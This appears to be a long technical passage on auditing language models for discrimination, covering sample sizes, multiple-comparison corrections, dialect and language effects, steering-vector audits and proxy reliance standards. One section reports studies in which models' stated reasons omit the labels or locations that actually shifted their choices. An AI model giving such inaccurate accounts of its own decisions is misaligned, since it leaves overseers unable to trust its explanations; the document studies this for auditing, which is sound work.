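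Hu and colleagues define inconsistency as the share of documents for which the prediction changes when a detail changes. They calculate this for each detail and average the results, giving more weight to details with more usable documents. At temperature 0, inconsistency ranged from 7.5% to 58.8% across 15 models, with a median of 17.3%. At temperature 1, it ranged from 27.8% to 83.7%.

These figures aren't comparable with the 11% in the lending example, because a prison sentence can change by a single month, while a loan decision has to reverse to count. The measure also doesn't subtract a noise floor. For Amazon's Nova Lite, inconsistency rose from 18.6% to 83.7% when the temperature went from 0 to 1. Since the kinds of changes tested were the same, most of that increase must be random variation.

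To separate bias from inconsistency, the researchers estimated whether each detail shifted sentences in a consistent direction, comparing each document only with other versions of itself. They then counted how many of the 96 comparisons were significant at the 10% level. Chance alone would produce about ten. Microsoft's Phi 4 had 39 at temperature 0, far too many to be a coincidence, while LFM 40B had 12, which could easily be due to chance.

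LFM 40B was also the most inconsistent model at temperature 0, and the less consistent models generally showed fewer significant biases. Phi 4's count of significant biases fell from 39 to 12 at the higher temperature, as its inconsistency rose from 17.3% to 76.5%. Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness may hide bias. This is consistent with the statistics, because noisier answers make a consistent preference harder to detect with the same number of cases. A noisy model can therefore show no significant bias when a steadier model with the same preference would.

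They also compared the predictions with real judges' sentences to measure whether errors were larger for one group. Unequal error is different from bias. If the real sentence is 150 months, a model that predicts 100 for men and 200 for women is biased against women, but its error is 50 months for both.

### How many cases an audit needs

Before running an audit, the auditor can estimate the smallest gap it would reliably find. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, use this formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

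minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × *s* / √*n*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. In the lending example it is about 0.33, so the smallest detectable gap is about 2.9 points with 1,000 pairs and more than nine points with 100. Detecting a one-point gap would take about 8,600 pairs, or about 3,900 if the flip rate were 5% instead of 11%.

An auditor could lower the noise by running each case five times and taking the majority decision. This lowered the noise floor by 39% in Bellibatlu and colleagues' main test. As with averaging over random orders, the auditor should use majority decisions only if the lender does too.

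These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share an application often aren't. Many audits reuse applications, for example by combining 50 applications with 20 pairs of names to create 1,000 pairs. If one application is borderline, its decision may flip with many of the names, and those flips are evidence about only one unusual application. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of pairs per application and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 20 pairs per application and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 4.8, and the 1,000 pairs carry about as much information as 208 independent ones. The confidence interval for the three-point gap would then run from about −1.5 to 7.5, so the gap would no longer be statistically distinguishable from zero.

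Young and Matthews faced a severe version of this problem. They began with six descriptions of patients in acute pain and compared seven combinations of race and sex with a White man. They ran each many times but still had only six cases. If each case is equally likely to favour either patient, all six will favour the same one with a probability of 2/64, or 0.031. That was the lowest p-value any comparison could reach, and the threshold after correcting for seven comparisons was about 0.007. More runs would not have lowered it, so they added 50 cases written by a clinician for an earlier study.

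An audit also needs more than one name per group, because otherwise a reaction to that particular name can't be told apart from a reaction to the group. Young and Matthews used two names per group for their own cases and ten for the others. An auditor can estimate the uncertainty by treating each case as a single unit, then leave out each name in turn to see whether the result depends on it.

### Correcting for many comparisons

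The more groups and outcomes an auditor compares, the more likely the auditor is to find a significant difference by chance. At the 5% level, 20 comparisons with no real differences produce one significant result on average.

The *Holm correction* limits the chance of even one false finding. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. The lending result, with a *p*-value of about 0.004, would pass if it were the smallest of seven, where the threshold is 0.007, but not if it were the smallest of 36, where the threshold is 0.0014.

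The *Benjamini-Hochberg correction* is more lenient than Holm. It limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones, so it suits screening hundreds of comparisons to decide which to investigate further. An employer about to abandon a system because of one result might prefer Holm. Neither correction works if the auditor leaves out comparisons with uninteresting results.

### When "no difference found" means something

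A result that isn't significant may mean that the model treats the groups alike or that the audit was too small to detect a difference. An *equivalence test* distinguishes between these. The auditor chooses in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and declares the groups equivalent only if the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin.

In the version of the lending example with 55 flips each way, the gap is zero and the interval extends about 1.7 points on either side. An auditor with a margin of two points could conclude that the average approval rates are equivalent. With only 100 pairs and the same flip rate, the interval would extend about 5.5 points on either side, too wide to rule out a gap of five. In the original version, with 70 and 40 flips, the interval runs from 1.3 to 4.7 points. That gap is statistically significant but would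 still count as equivalent with a margin of five points, so the conclusion depends on the choice of margin as well as the data.

The pain study shows how much null results can vary in strength within one audit. In the larger part of the study, Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models, and none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Every difference in estimated pain was equivalent to zero within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. They acknowledge that this margin is generous, but for the clinician's cases, 237 of 238 comparisons were also within a quarter of a point. That is good evidence that these models gave the patients nearly equal pain scores.

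The evidence on opioids was weaker. In the first part of the study, the data could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid. Young and Matthews say they detected no difference, but do not claim to have proved there was none. They also chose the Hispanic and Asian names themselves, without testing which race people or models associated with them, so the results for those names may partly reflect how weakly the names signaled race.

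An auditor can test the analysis by planting a known difference, as Vohra and Ravikiran did with their triage rankings. In the lending example, the auditor could change 20 approvals in A to denials and check that the estimated gap rises by two points, with an interval narrow enough to detect the change. This would catch a coding mistake or a sample that is too small. Showing that the model detected the cue requires a separate test of recoverability.

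### What records of real decisions add

Records of live decisions can include some information that matched pairs leave out, such as which jobs each group applies for. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. One company, pymetrics, screened all the applicants.

The pymetrics software had applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and machine-learning models used the results to recommend some applicants to the employer. Because the software did not use a language model or read résumés, the findings provide little evidence about how often language models discriminate, but they do show how the same measurements work on real decisions.

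Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But of the positions the researchers could assess individually, 10.62% had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a significant difference. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* uses the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs to explain the discrepancy. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White applicants apply for each job. The tool recommends 80 Black and 60 White applicants for the warehouse job, and 30 Black and 50 White applicants for the finance job. Each group gets 110 recommendations, so the combined ratio of Black to White recommendations is 1, but the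 ratio for finance is 0.6. The gender gaps in the PNAS study of language models cancelled out across occupations in the same way.

The records also include people's applications to different employers. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. An audit of a single employer can't detect this, and it may also matter for language models if many employers use the same one.

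Live records also have serious gaps. About 60% of the applicants had not reported their race, and the researchers could assess a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported theirs. They also had no independent measure of how well anyone would do the job, so the records alone can't show whether a low ratio came from a proxy unrelated to the job or from a real difference among applicants.

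## Tracing how an unstated correlate changes the decision

Once an auditor has found a difference too large for chance, the next job is to find its cause. Suppose a lender's model approves fewer applicants from district X than equally qualified applicants from elsewhere. It could get there by any of three routes:

- *Inference:* the model takes the address as a sign that the applicant belongs to the minority group living in X, and applies what it associates with that group.
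- *Direct weight:* the model counts the address itself against the applicant, whoever they are, perhaps because it associates the district with falling house prices.
- *Style:* people from X write their supporting letters in a different dialect, and the model reacts to the wording.

The cause matters because deleting the address would stop the model from weighing it directly but would leave the letter in place. Each route has a test that helps distinguish it from the others.

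| Route | Test | Result that points to this route |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | State the same group or place in both versions | The gap shrinks or disappears |
| Direct weight | State the same group in both versions and change only the field | The gap remains |
| Style | Rewrite both letters in standard wording, keeping the facts and the stated group | The gap disappears |

To test whether the model gives the correlate direct weight, the auditor can also replace its real values with neutral labels in the same order, such as Band 1 to Band 5, and see whether the model reacts to the ranking alone. These tests put the withheld attribute back into the prompt, so they should be used only for diagnosis. Models can treat a stated attribute differently from a hinted one, so the auditor should compare versions of the prompt that both state it.

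A correlate can affect a model's decision in several ways at once. In the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B may have used the tract's minority percentage to guess the applicant's race, or it may have treated the percentage itself as a risk factor. Stating the applicant's race and changing only the percentage would help separate these two effects.

### One patient in six languages

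The most detailed test of inference concerns country rather than ethnic group. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The patient was 38 and had a two-week headache that painkillers didn't relieve, worsening vision, morning nausea and occasional spots before the eyes. These symptoms could indicate a tension headache or dangerous pressure inside the skull, so the right response was open to judgement.

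The model scored the severity from 1 to 10 and chose among the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Wong ran each version 30 times, first with no location and then with a sentence, in the prompt's language, telling the model to assume the patient was in the United States.

| Language | Average severity, no location | Emergency room, no location | Emergency room, US stated |
|---|---|---|---|
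| English | 7.7 | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 8.0 | 0.0% | 46.7% |

With no location given, the model sent the English-speaking patient to the emergency room in nine of 30 runs and the Japanese-speaking patient in none. If language had no effect, a difference that large would occur about 0.2% of the time. The severity scores suggest that the model understood the symptoms in every language, but they are a weak check because averages of 8.0 in four languages suggest that it answered 8 almost every time.

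Wong proposes that the model guesses the country from the language and then applies that country's habits. In Japan, patients usually start at a clinic, while American doctors are quicker to send people to hospital as a precaution. The added location raised the emergency rate by 47 to 77 points in the other five languages but by only ten in English, a change that could be due to chance. This supports Wong's explanation, since the location should matter less in English if the model already assumed that English speakers were in the United States.

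Wong then reversed the test by keeping the prompt in English and placing the patient abroad. The referral rate fell from 30% to 6.7% for Tokyo and to zero for Mumbai. The Mumbai result is strong, but a drop like Tokyo's, from nine referrals to two, would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

In the last control, a *back-translation*, the model translated the Japanese prompt into English and then assessed the translation. The emergency rate rose from zero to 36.7%, so the Japanese text contained all the information the model needed to recommend the emergency room. But translation removes any hint of Japan along with the Japanese wording, so this control doesn't show whether the model inferred a location or reacted to the language itself. The location sentences are better evidence for inference because they leave the rest of the text unchanged.

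If the guessed country were the whole explanation, naming the United States as the location should have brought all six languages to about the same rate, but the model sent the patient to the emergency room in 12 of 30 English runs and 29 of 30 Chinese runs. Perhaps it treated a Chinese speaker in America as a visitor with no regular doctor, or perhaps the instruction had a stronger effect in some languages. Wong also didn't test the Japanese prompt with a Japanese location added. If the model was already answering as if for Japan, that sentence should have changed nothing, so any change would have shown how much an extra sentence by itself affects the answer.

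The experiment covers one model and one patient. With 30 runs, the 95% interval around the English rate runs from 17% to 48%. More runs would narrow it, but they wouldn't show whether a patient with chest pain would get the same treatment. Wong didn't have native speakers or medical professionals check the prompts, or compare the answers with those of doctors in each country, so the results don't show which rate is medically right. If Wong's explanation holds, the people at risk include those like a Hindi speaker in San Francisco who gets advice suited to Mumbai.

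### Questions that leave out the country

Wong had to infer the model's assumed country from its medical advice. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, looked for the assumption directly. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", and left out anything that would identify a country. They gave each prompt to seven American and Chinese models in English and Mandarin, with three system prompts. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers relied on. A second coder independently labelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the annotator on 83%.

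When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts used American rules, and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules. All seven models showed the same pattern, wherever their developers were based. Models from Chinese developers used American rules for 81.1% of English prompts in this condition.

With no system prompt, the models often compared several countries or spoke generally in English instead of choosing one country. They chose one more readily in Chinese. The American models used American rules in 29.2% of their English answers and China's rules in 42.9% of their Chinese ones. A chatbot instructed to be brief and definite is therefore more likely to give a user the wrong country's rules without warning.

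Wang and Suresh don't claim to have isolated the effect of language. The translations may differ in wording, and companies may add hidden instructions for users in particular countries. Their audit included nothing like Wong's location sentences, and it asked for information instead of a decision about a person. But the audit makes the first step of Wong's explanation more plausible, because the assumed country appears in the answers.

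### Dialect as a group cue and as style

With dialect, it is hard to separate a model's inference about group from its response to style, because the same words signal a group and change how a text reads. In the best-known early work, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) adapted the *matched guise technique*, which linguists developed in the 1960s. Listeners in the original experiments heard recordings in two languages or dialects and judged the speakers' traits.

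Hofmann and colleagues gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, pairs of texts in African American English and Standard American English, some matched in meaning and some not. The prompts never mentioned race. According to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, the researchers asked the models to describe the speaker of each text, and all the models gave overwhelmingly negative stereotypes for the African American English. The models were also more likely to assign its speakers to less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death.

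Yet the models' stereotypes were more positive when the prompts explicitly named African Americans. If a model had simply inferred "Black" from the dialect and applied the stereotypes it produced when race was named, the two results should have agreed. The dialect may have triggered other associations, or the models may have penalized any nonstandard wording. Comparing two varieties can't distinguish between these explanations.

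*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), a later study from Dalhousie University, added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the two American varieties. Both Nigerian varieties point to a Black speaker, but Nigerian Standard English is more formal and prestigious than Pidgin. A model that reacts to race should treat the two alike, while one that reacts to prestige should prefer Nigerian Standard English.

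The researchers wrote 260 sets of sentences, each with the same meaning in all four varieties. Ten open models judged the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate, so that the researchers could see whether bias changed as the relationship became closer. They measured the probability that each model gave to words such as "reliable" and "shady". Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that the experiment produced over half a million scored observations and that the models associated different varieties with different stereotypes.

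Interviewed by Smith (2026) in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah argues that ordinary tests of a model's output will miss this bias because it lies in the word probabilities, not the final text. But a shift in probabilities that never changes the text may also never change who gets the flat, so a landlord would still need to test the actual decision. Orji recommends that organisations test a model on their own users' dialects before releasing it to the public.

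Another way to separate group from style is to name the group without using its dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for Germany, where more than 40% of people speak a regional dialect. Some prompts labelled a person as a dialect speaker, while others showed the model a sentence in one of seven dialects, such as Bavarian, or its standard German equivalent. With both kinds of prompt, all the models were biased against dialect speakers in the adjectives they chose and the decisions they made. The label produced more bias than the dialect did. Unusual wording can't explain the label's effect, so it must come from the models' associations with the group.

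This is the reverse of the American pattern, where naming the group brought out the more favourable view. One possible reason is that developers train models not to disparage Black people but haven't done the same for Bavarians. An auditor can test both influences in one experiment by writing four versions of each case, combining dialect or standard wording with a label that identifies the speaker as a dialect or standard speaker. Changing the wording while keeping the label the same gives the better estimate of the effect of style.

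Style can also affect a decision without the model having any attitude towards the speaker. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that models recognised matched standard and dialect texts as having the same meaning but still performed worse on dialect. The gap built up over several stages, starting with tokenization, which splits text into the pieces a model processes. A triage model could therefore underrate the urgency of a patient's case because it handles the patient's wording poorly. An auditor can check for this by asking the model to list the facts in each version before it decides. OLMo 2's response to dialect in Tonneau and colleagues' tests may also have been a reaction to style.

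Accent raises the same problem in recorded interviews. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a University of Washington study in which Google and OpenAI models scored American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian speakers reading the same script. As a simple control, the auditor can give the model an accurate transcript instead of the recording. If the gap disappears, it came from the sound of the recording.

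### Changing the model's internal activity

All these tests change the text, which usually alters more than one thing. An auditor with access to a model's internals can leave the text alone and instead change the model's representation of the group. Each layer of the model turns the text into a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers, called a *steering vector*, that corresponds to a concept such as gender. Adding this vector to the activations makes the model process the text as if the concept were more strongly present.

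Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, turned this into an audit. To find the gender direction, they ran the model on sentences with masculine, feminine and neutral associations and compared the activations. They then took the case under test, removed any direct mention of gender, and changed its activations *h* to

*h*′ = *h* − *ρu* + *λv*

Here *u* is the direction scaled to length one, and *ρ* is how far the case already lies along it, compared with neutral text. Subtracting *ρu* brings the case to a neutral point. The vector *v* is the same direction, scaled so that *λ* = −1 and *λ* = 1 mark the ends of the model's normal range. The researchers moved *λ* from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, recorded the decision each time and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the model's *sensitivity* to gender.

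They applied the method to four invented tasks:

- In the judicial task, the model convicted or acquitted a defendant, or chose between life imprisonment and death, with one quotation from the defendant as the only evidence.
- In credit scoring, it rated 1,000 German loan applicants as good or bad risks.
- In admissions, it accepted or rejected university applicants.
- In the medical task, it answered exam questions about patients.

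Steering was compared with ordinary prompt tests that changed the stated gender or race, the first name or the dialect. The two methods mostly agreed on admissions and medicine, where the differences were usually below one percentage point. They disagreed elsewhere. In credit scoring, Llama 3.1 8B showed a gender gap of less than one point in the prompt test, but steering gave a sensitivity of about five points, with men more likely to get a "bad" rating.

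The judicial task produced the largest disagreements. The table shows the effect on conviction rates in percentage points, where a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants. Saul 7B is a model trained on legal documents.

| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, vector from dialect | Steering, vector from identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
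| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul 7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

Cyberey and colleagues argue that steering is the more robust method because its two versions never give opposite directions for the bias, while the prompt tests often do. The figure of nearly 20 points for Saul is much less robust, since it fell to 4.6 with the other vector. Cyberey and colleagues attribute the difference to the two vectors coming from different layers and having different scales. The identity texts came from people who wrote once as themselves and once as someone of another race. The dialect vector may also contain some style, because it was made by comparing African American tweets and other dialect texts with standard versions.

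The slope in the table gives the change in Saul's conviction rate for one full unit of *λ*, and a real record may move the model much less than that. If redacted records from Black and White defendants lay 0.1 units apart along the race direction, for example, a slope of 20 would predict a gap of about two points. The table therefore does not show that Saul convicts Black defendants 20 points more often. To estimate the gap in real cases, an auditor has to measure both the slope and how far the records lie along the direction.

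Steering can still expose a risk that tests with weak cues miss. When Cyberey and colleagues put strong implicit gender cues into the text, the gaps found by prompting grew closer to those estimated by steering. Editing a model's internal activity can also link a particular cue to the model's inference of a protected attribute, as in Karvonen and Marks' test of college affiliations. This requires access to the model's internals, so most outside audits of commercial models can't use it.

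### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

Asking a model why it made a decision is much easier than running any of these tests. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the model's stated reason mentions what changed the decision. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, chose the better of two texts and gave a brief reason. There were 100 pairs of factual answers to questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A label after each text made an invented claim about it, such as that its author was educated or that it dated from 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

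The paper defines the *verdict shift rate* as the share of choices that change when the labels swap. But its tables report something closer to a group gap, or how much more often the model chose the first text when that text had the favoured label. The *cue acknowledgement rate* is the share of written reasons that explicitly mention the label.

In this selection of the results, a positive shift favours the label named first.

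| Labels | Model and texts | Verdict shift (points) | Cue acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or old text | Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 71 | 0% |
| New or old text | Gemma 3 27B, factual answers | 37 | 46% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3 235B, stories | 74 | 13% |
| Old or young author | Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 29 | 0% |
| Male or female author | Claude 3 Haiku, stories | −6 | 0% |
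| Black or White author | Qwen3 235B, factual answers | −3 | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku had a very strong preference for new stories, but none of its reasons mentioned the date. Qwen mentioned race in 46% of its reasons, although the race label barely changed its choices on average. Whether a reason mentions a cue therefore doesn't show whether the cue affected the choice. Across all the labels, the models mentioned the cue in about 10% of their reasons for factual answers and 2% of their reasons for stories, even though the labels shifted story choices more on average.

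The shifts for gender and ethnicity were small in every model, between −6 and 8 points. With 100 pairs, shifts of a few points could easily be chance, and flips in opposite directions could have cancelled out. These results are only weak evidence that the models ignored those labels.

The labels were also stated in the prompt, so a model could have acknowledged one by copying a word. With an unstated correlate, there is no such word to copy. In Wong's experiment, the reasons described the same medical concerns in every language and never mentioned a location, even though changing the location changed the advice. The reason codes in the mortgage audit were no more reliable, since some cited facts that weren't in the application.

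The order of the answer may be part of the problem. Wong, and Marioriyad and colleagues, both requested a format that listed the decision before the reason. A model that follows that order has already given its decision when it starts to explain. Asking for the reason first doesn't reliably solve the problem, since Claude Sonnet 4 still didn't mention race or gender in Karvonen and Marks' audit.

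An auditor can still use a model's explanations to decide what to test next. If an explanation describes one applicant's letter as "unprofessional" but describes the same content favorably when it is written in standard English, the auditor may suspect that style affected the decision, and can check by rewriting the letter and running the case again.

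## Judging whether a difference is justified

An auditor may find that changing an applicant's address to district X turns an approval into a denial, and that the model is weighing the address itself. Readers will disagree about whether this is discrimination or sound underwriting, because they disagree about how much *reliance* on the address is acceptable. Reliance is how much the probability of a decision changes when only proxies such as the address change.

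There are three common positions:

- *Zero reliance:* the decision should never move with a proxy.
- *Proportionate reliance:* the decision may move as far as the proxy predicts the outcome, such as repayment or illness.
- *Barred proxies:* some proxies should have no influence even when they predict the outcome, while others may count.

### The case for each standard

Under zero reliance, a lender judges applicants on their own records, not their neighbours'. This standard is also the easiest to enforce, because any consistent change counts against the model and the lender can't defend it with statistics the applicant can't check. But almost every useful field, including income, varies with race somewhere, so applying the standard literally would leave a lender with almost no useful information. Someone has to decide which fields describe the applicant's ability to repay and which are only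 proxies, and this is as hard as choosing Dwork and colleagues' measure of how similar two people are.

The argument for proportionate reliance is that ignoring real information does harm, sometimes to the people the rule should protect. A triage model that ignores a neighbourhood's polluted air may underestimate asthma among its residents. The weakness of this standard is that the model applies a group's average to individuals who may differ greatly from that average. The standard also requires reliable data on outcomes.

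Supporters of barring proxies reply that some predictions are accurate only because people act on them. If lenders avoid a district, house prices there fall, loans secured on those houses become riskier, and the extra risk seems to justify avoiding the district. Barring the address interrupts that cycle, though it makes predictions somewhat less accurate. Since December 2012, EU law has similarly barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums on new policies because of their sex, even where accident statistics would support it. A ban on a proxy such as an address is harder to enforce than a ban on sex itself, because a model may reconstruct the barred field from the remaining data.

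### A neighbourhood in lending

Suppose a lender denies any loan with a predicted default risk above 8%. Among applicants with the same finances, those in district X default one percentage point more often than those elsewhere.

An applicant whose finances suggest a risk of 7.5% outside X would have a risk of 8.5% inside it. Under proportionate reliance, the lender may approve this applicant outside X but deny them inside it. An applicant with a risk of 4% outside X would have a risk of 5% inside it, so the lender should approve the loan in both places. If the model denies the loan in X, it is relying on the address more than the evidence supports. Under zero reliance, each applicant must get the same decision in both districts. A lender that bars some proxies might exclude the postcode and the share of minority residents but still use a valuation of the particular house.

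The extra point of risk is what the address adds to the rest of the file, so it may shrink when the file contains more about the applicant. The mortgage prompts that Agarwal and colleagues used had no credit score or savings, so the neighbourhood could have predicted more there than it would in a complete application. A lender that finds an address highly predictive should first check whether it is missing facts about the applicant.

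### A location in triage

A patient's location can matter medically. A fever is more likely to be malaria in some countries than in others, and a patient who lives three hours from a hospital may need to set out sooner. A triage model that did not rely on location at all would ignore both facts.

Proportionate reliance would let the model use details such as the patient's country, but how much weight they should get depends on the outcome the model is supposed to predict. In Wong's experiment, the advice for the same headache changed with the country, perhaps because doctors in some countries send more patients to hospital as a precaution. If so, country should get a lot of weight in a model that predicts what doctors do, but it might deserve none in a model that predicts whether the patient has dangerous pressure in the skull.

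A hospital that bars some proxies could let the model use a patient's stated location but not guess the location from the patient's language.

An audit can inform the choice between these standards but can't make it:

| Standard | What an audit can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reliance | Whether decisions move with the proxy by more than chance | Which fields count as proxies |
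| Proportionate reliance | Whether they move further than the proxy's predictive value supports | Whether the recorded outcome is the right one to predict |
| Barred proxies | Whether a barred field, or a substitute for it, still moves decisions | Which fields to bar |

### Measuring reliance against the evidence

Most audits record whether a decision changed. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, also calculated how much it should have changed. They compared each model's reliance on the proxies with an *evidence reference*, the level of reliance that the proxies' predictive value would support.

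The researchers invented patients so that they would know exactly what each field predicted. Each patient belonged to one of two groups that the prompt never mentioned. In the main version, each patient had twelve numeric fields. Eight were task fields, which always affected the patient's true risk and didn't vary with the group. The other four were proxies, whose values varied with the group, and the researchers could set their effect on true risk to zero or to a chosen amount. The model read about two patients and picked which one to prioritise.

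To measure reliance, Wu and Xiao took one patient from each pair and generated the proxy values the patient would have in each group. They kept the patient's task fields and the other patient the same, and showed all 99 pairs in both orders. If a model picks the patient in 50% of prompts with one group's values and 71% with the other's, its reliance is 21 percentage points.

They used two evidence references:

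- The *full-information reference* applies the true rule that generated the risks. When the proxies have no effect on risk, this reference is exactly zero.
- The *reference learner* is a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 patients with known risk scores that the language model receives as examples. It shows what a statistical method could learn from those examples.

Wu and Xiao gave the learner the general form of the rule and the amount of noise in the scores, which made its task easier.

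The experiment tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.7-max, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without examples in the prompt, all four relied on proxies that predicted nothing. But that prompt stated that higher values meant greater severity, so the models may only have been following instructions. A second version left out that statement, gave 80 examples and asked the models to work out the pattern. In that version, the reference learner's average reliance on the proxies was zero. GPT relied on them most, by about 29 points, followed by Qwen (25), DeepSeek (24) and Sonnet (21).

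Wu and Xiao then made the proxies more predictive in steps, until the reference learner's reliance reached 23 points. They fitted a line to the results:

model's reliance = *α* + *γ* × learner's reliance

A slope *γ* of 1 would mean the model adjusted as much as the learner, and a slope of 0 would mean it didn't adjust at all. The pooled slope for Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05, so a 23-point rise in the reference raised the models' reliance by about one point. GPT's answers varied between runs, and a repeated measurement gave it a slope of 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.53.

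DeepSeek's results show what an audit would miss without a reference:

| | Proxies predict nothing | Proxies at their most predictive |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reliance | 24 points | 21 points |
| Reference learner's reliance | 0 points | 23 points |
| Difference | +24 points | −2 points |

An auditor who measured only the change in decisions would report nearly the same problem in both columns, which is correct if the standard is zero reliance. If the standard is proportionate reliance, all 24 points in the left column are excess, while the 21 points in the right column are about what the evidence supports. That match was a coincidence, since DeepSeek's reliance hardly changed when the proxies became useful.

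The figures of 21 to 29 points probably overstate the effect on a typical pair of patients, because Wu and Xiao balanced the pairs across small, medium and large differences in risk. In a smaller test without this balancing, the task fields determined most comparisons and the proxies had little effect. The task was also difficult for the models. With 80 examples and twelve fields, Sonnet's error rate in ranking pairs was 27.8 points higher than the learner's. Because Wu and Xiao varied only the proxies' predictive value, the low slopes may reflect a general weakness at learning weights from examples. When a six-field prompt included the scoring rule and its weights, Sonnet applied them and its reliance on the proxies was zero.

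In one twelve-field condition, the models' reliance differed by up to 16.7 points while their accuracy differed by only about two points, so checking accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem.

### Ordered labels and field names

Wu and Xiao suspected that the models were treating higher numbers as signs of greater need. To test this, they divided each uninformative proxy into four bands and labeled the bands in two ways. One version used level 1 to level 4, and the other used arbitrary two-letter codes that did not show the bands' order. The examples and patients were otherwise the same.

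| Model | Reliance with ordered labels | Reliance with arbitrary labels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

Ordered labels increased reliance in three models. Reliance also increased in DeepSeek, but that could be due to chance. A model can therefore favour one group without inferring anyone's membership, if the group tends to have higher values on a scale that the model treats as a measure of need. Qwen's result still shifted by about ten points with arbitrary codes, so order doesn't explain the whole effect.

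Deprivation scores, income bands and credit tiers are ordered and can vary with race. An auditor can replace the levels with arbitrary codes and see whether the model relies on them less. This test is easy to run, but it only detects whether the model is sensitive to how the levels are displayed. If higher deprivation predicts illness, responding to the order may be correct.

Without examples, renaming the proxies from biomarkers to neighbourhood and occupation terms also lowered reliance on them, by between 6.6 points (DeepSeek) and 20.7 points (Sonnet). This could reflect caution about social characteristics, but some of the drop was probably due to the ordinary meaning of the new names. One field became a "community health index", and a high value on such an index suggests less need rather than more.

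Sonnet's reliance on the socially named fields rose from −1.0 points without examples to 18.6 points with 80 examples, even though the fields still predicted nothing. Its reliance was 15.7 points when Wu and Xiao built the examples so that each proxy had exactly zero correlation with risk. An auditor who never gave Sonnet examples would have concluded that it ignored these fields.

### A test on hospital records

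Wu and Xiao also used real records of American diabetes patients from 1999 to 2008. Sonnet had to decide which of two discharged patients to call first. The researchers based the correct ranking on nine clinical fields used to predict readmission within 30 days. The prediction was weak, with a score of 0.598, where 0.5 is chance.

The proxies were the patient's payer (the insurer or programme covering the bill) and the source of the admission. Neither counted towards the correct ranking. The researchers never gave Sonnet the patient's race, but they replaced both proxies with ones typical of a clinically similar patient of the other race, Black or White.

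Across 1,200 pairs, the swap moved Sonnet's choices by an average of 0.2 points (interval −0.5 to 0.9), compared with 1.3 points for the reference learner. The swap changed the category of only 379 patients, and the effect among them was 0.5 points. This is good evidence that the two fields produced little average racial difference in this task.

Wu and Xiao then checked whether Sonnet would respond to the payer at all. They changed every target patient's payer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private insurer, to Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. They also changed the scoring rule so that Medicaid raised a patient's risk, and recalculated the examples to match. The full-information reference was 10.4 points, but Sonnet's decisions shifted by 40.3, which means it gave Medicaid patients priority far more often than the rule supported.

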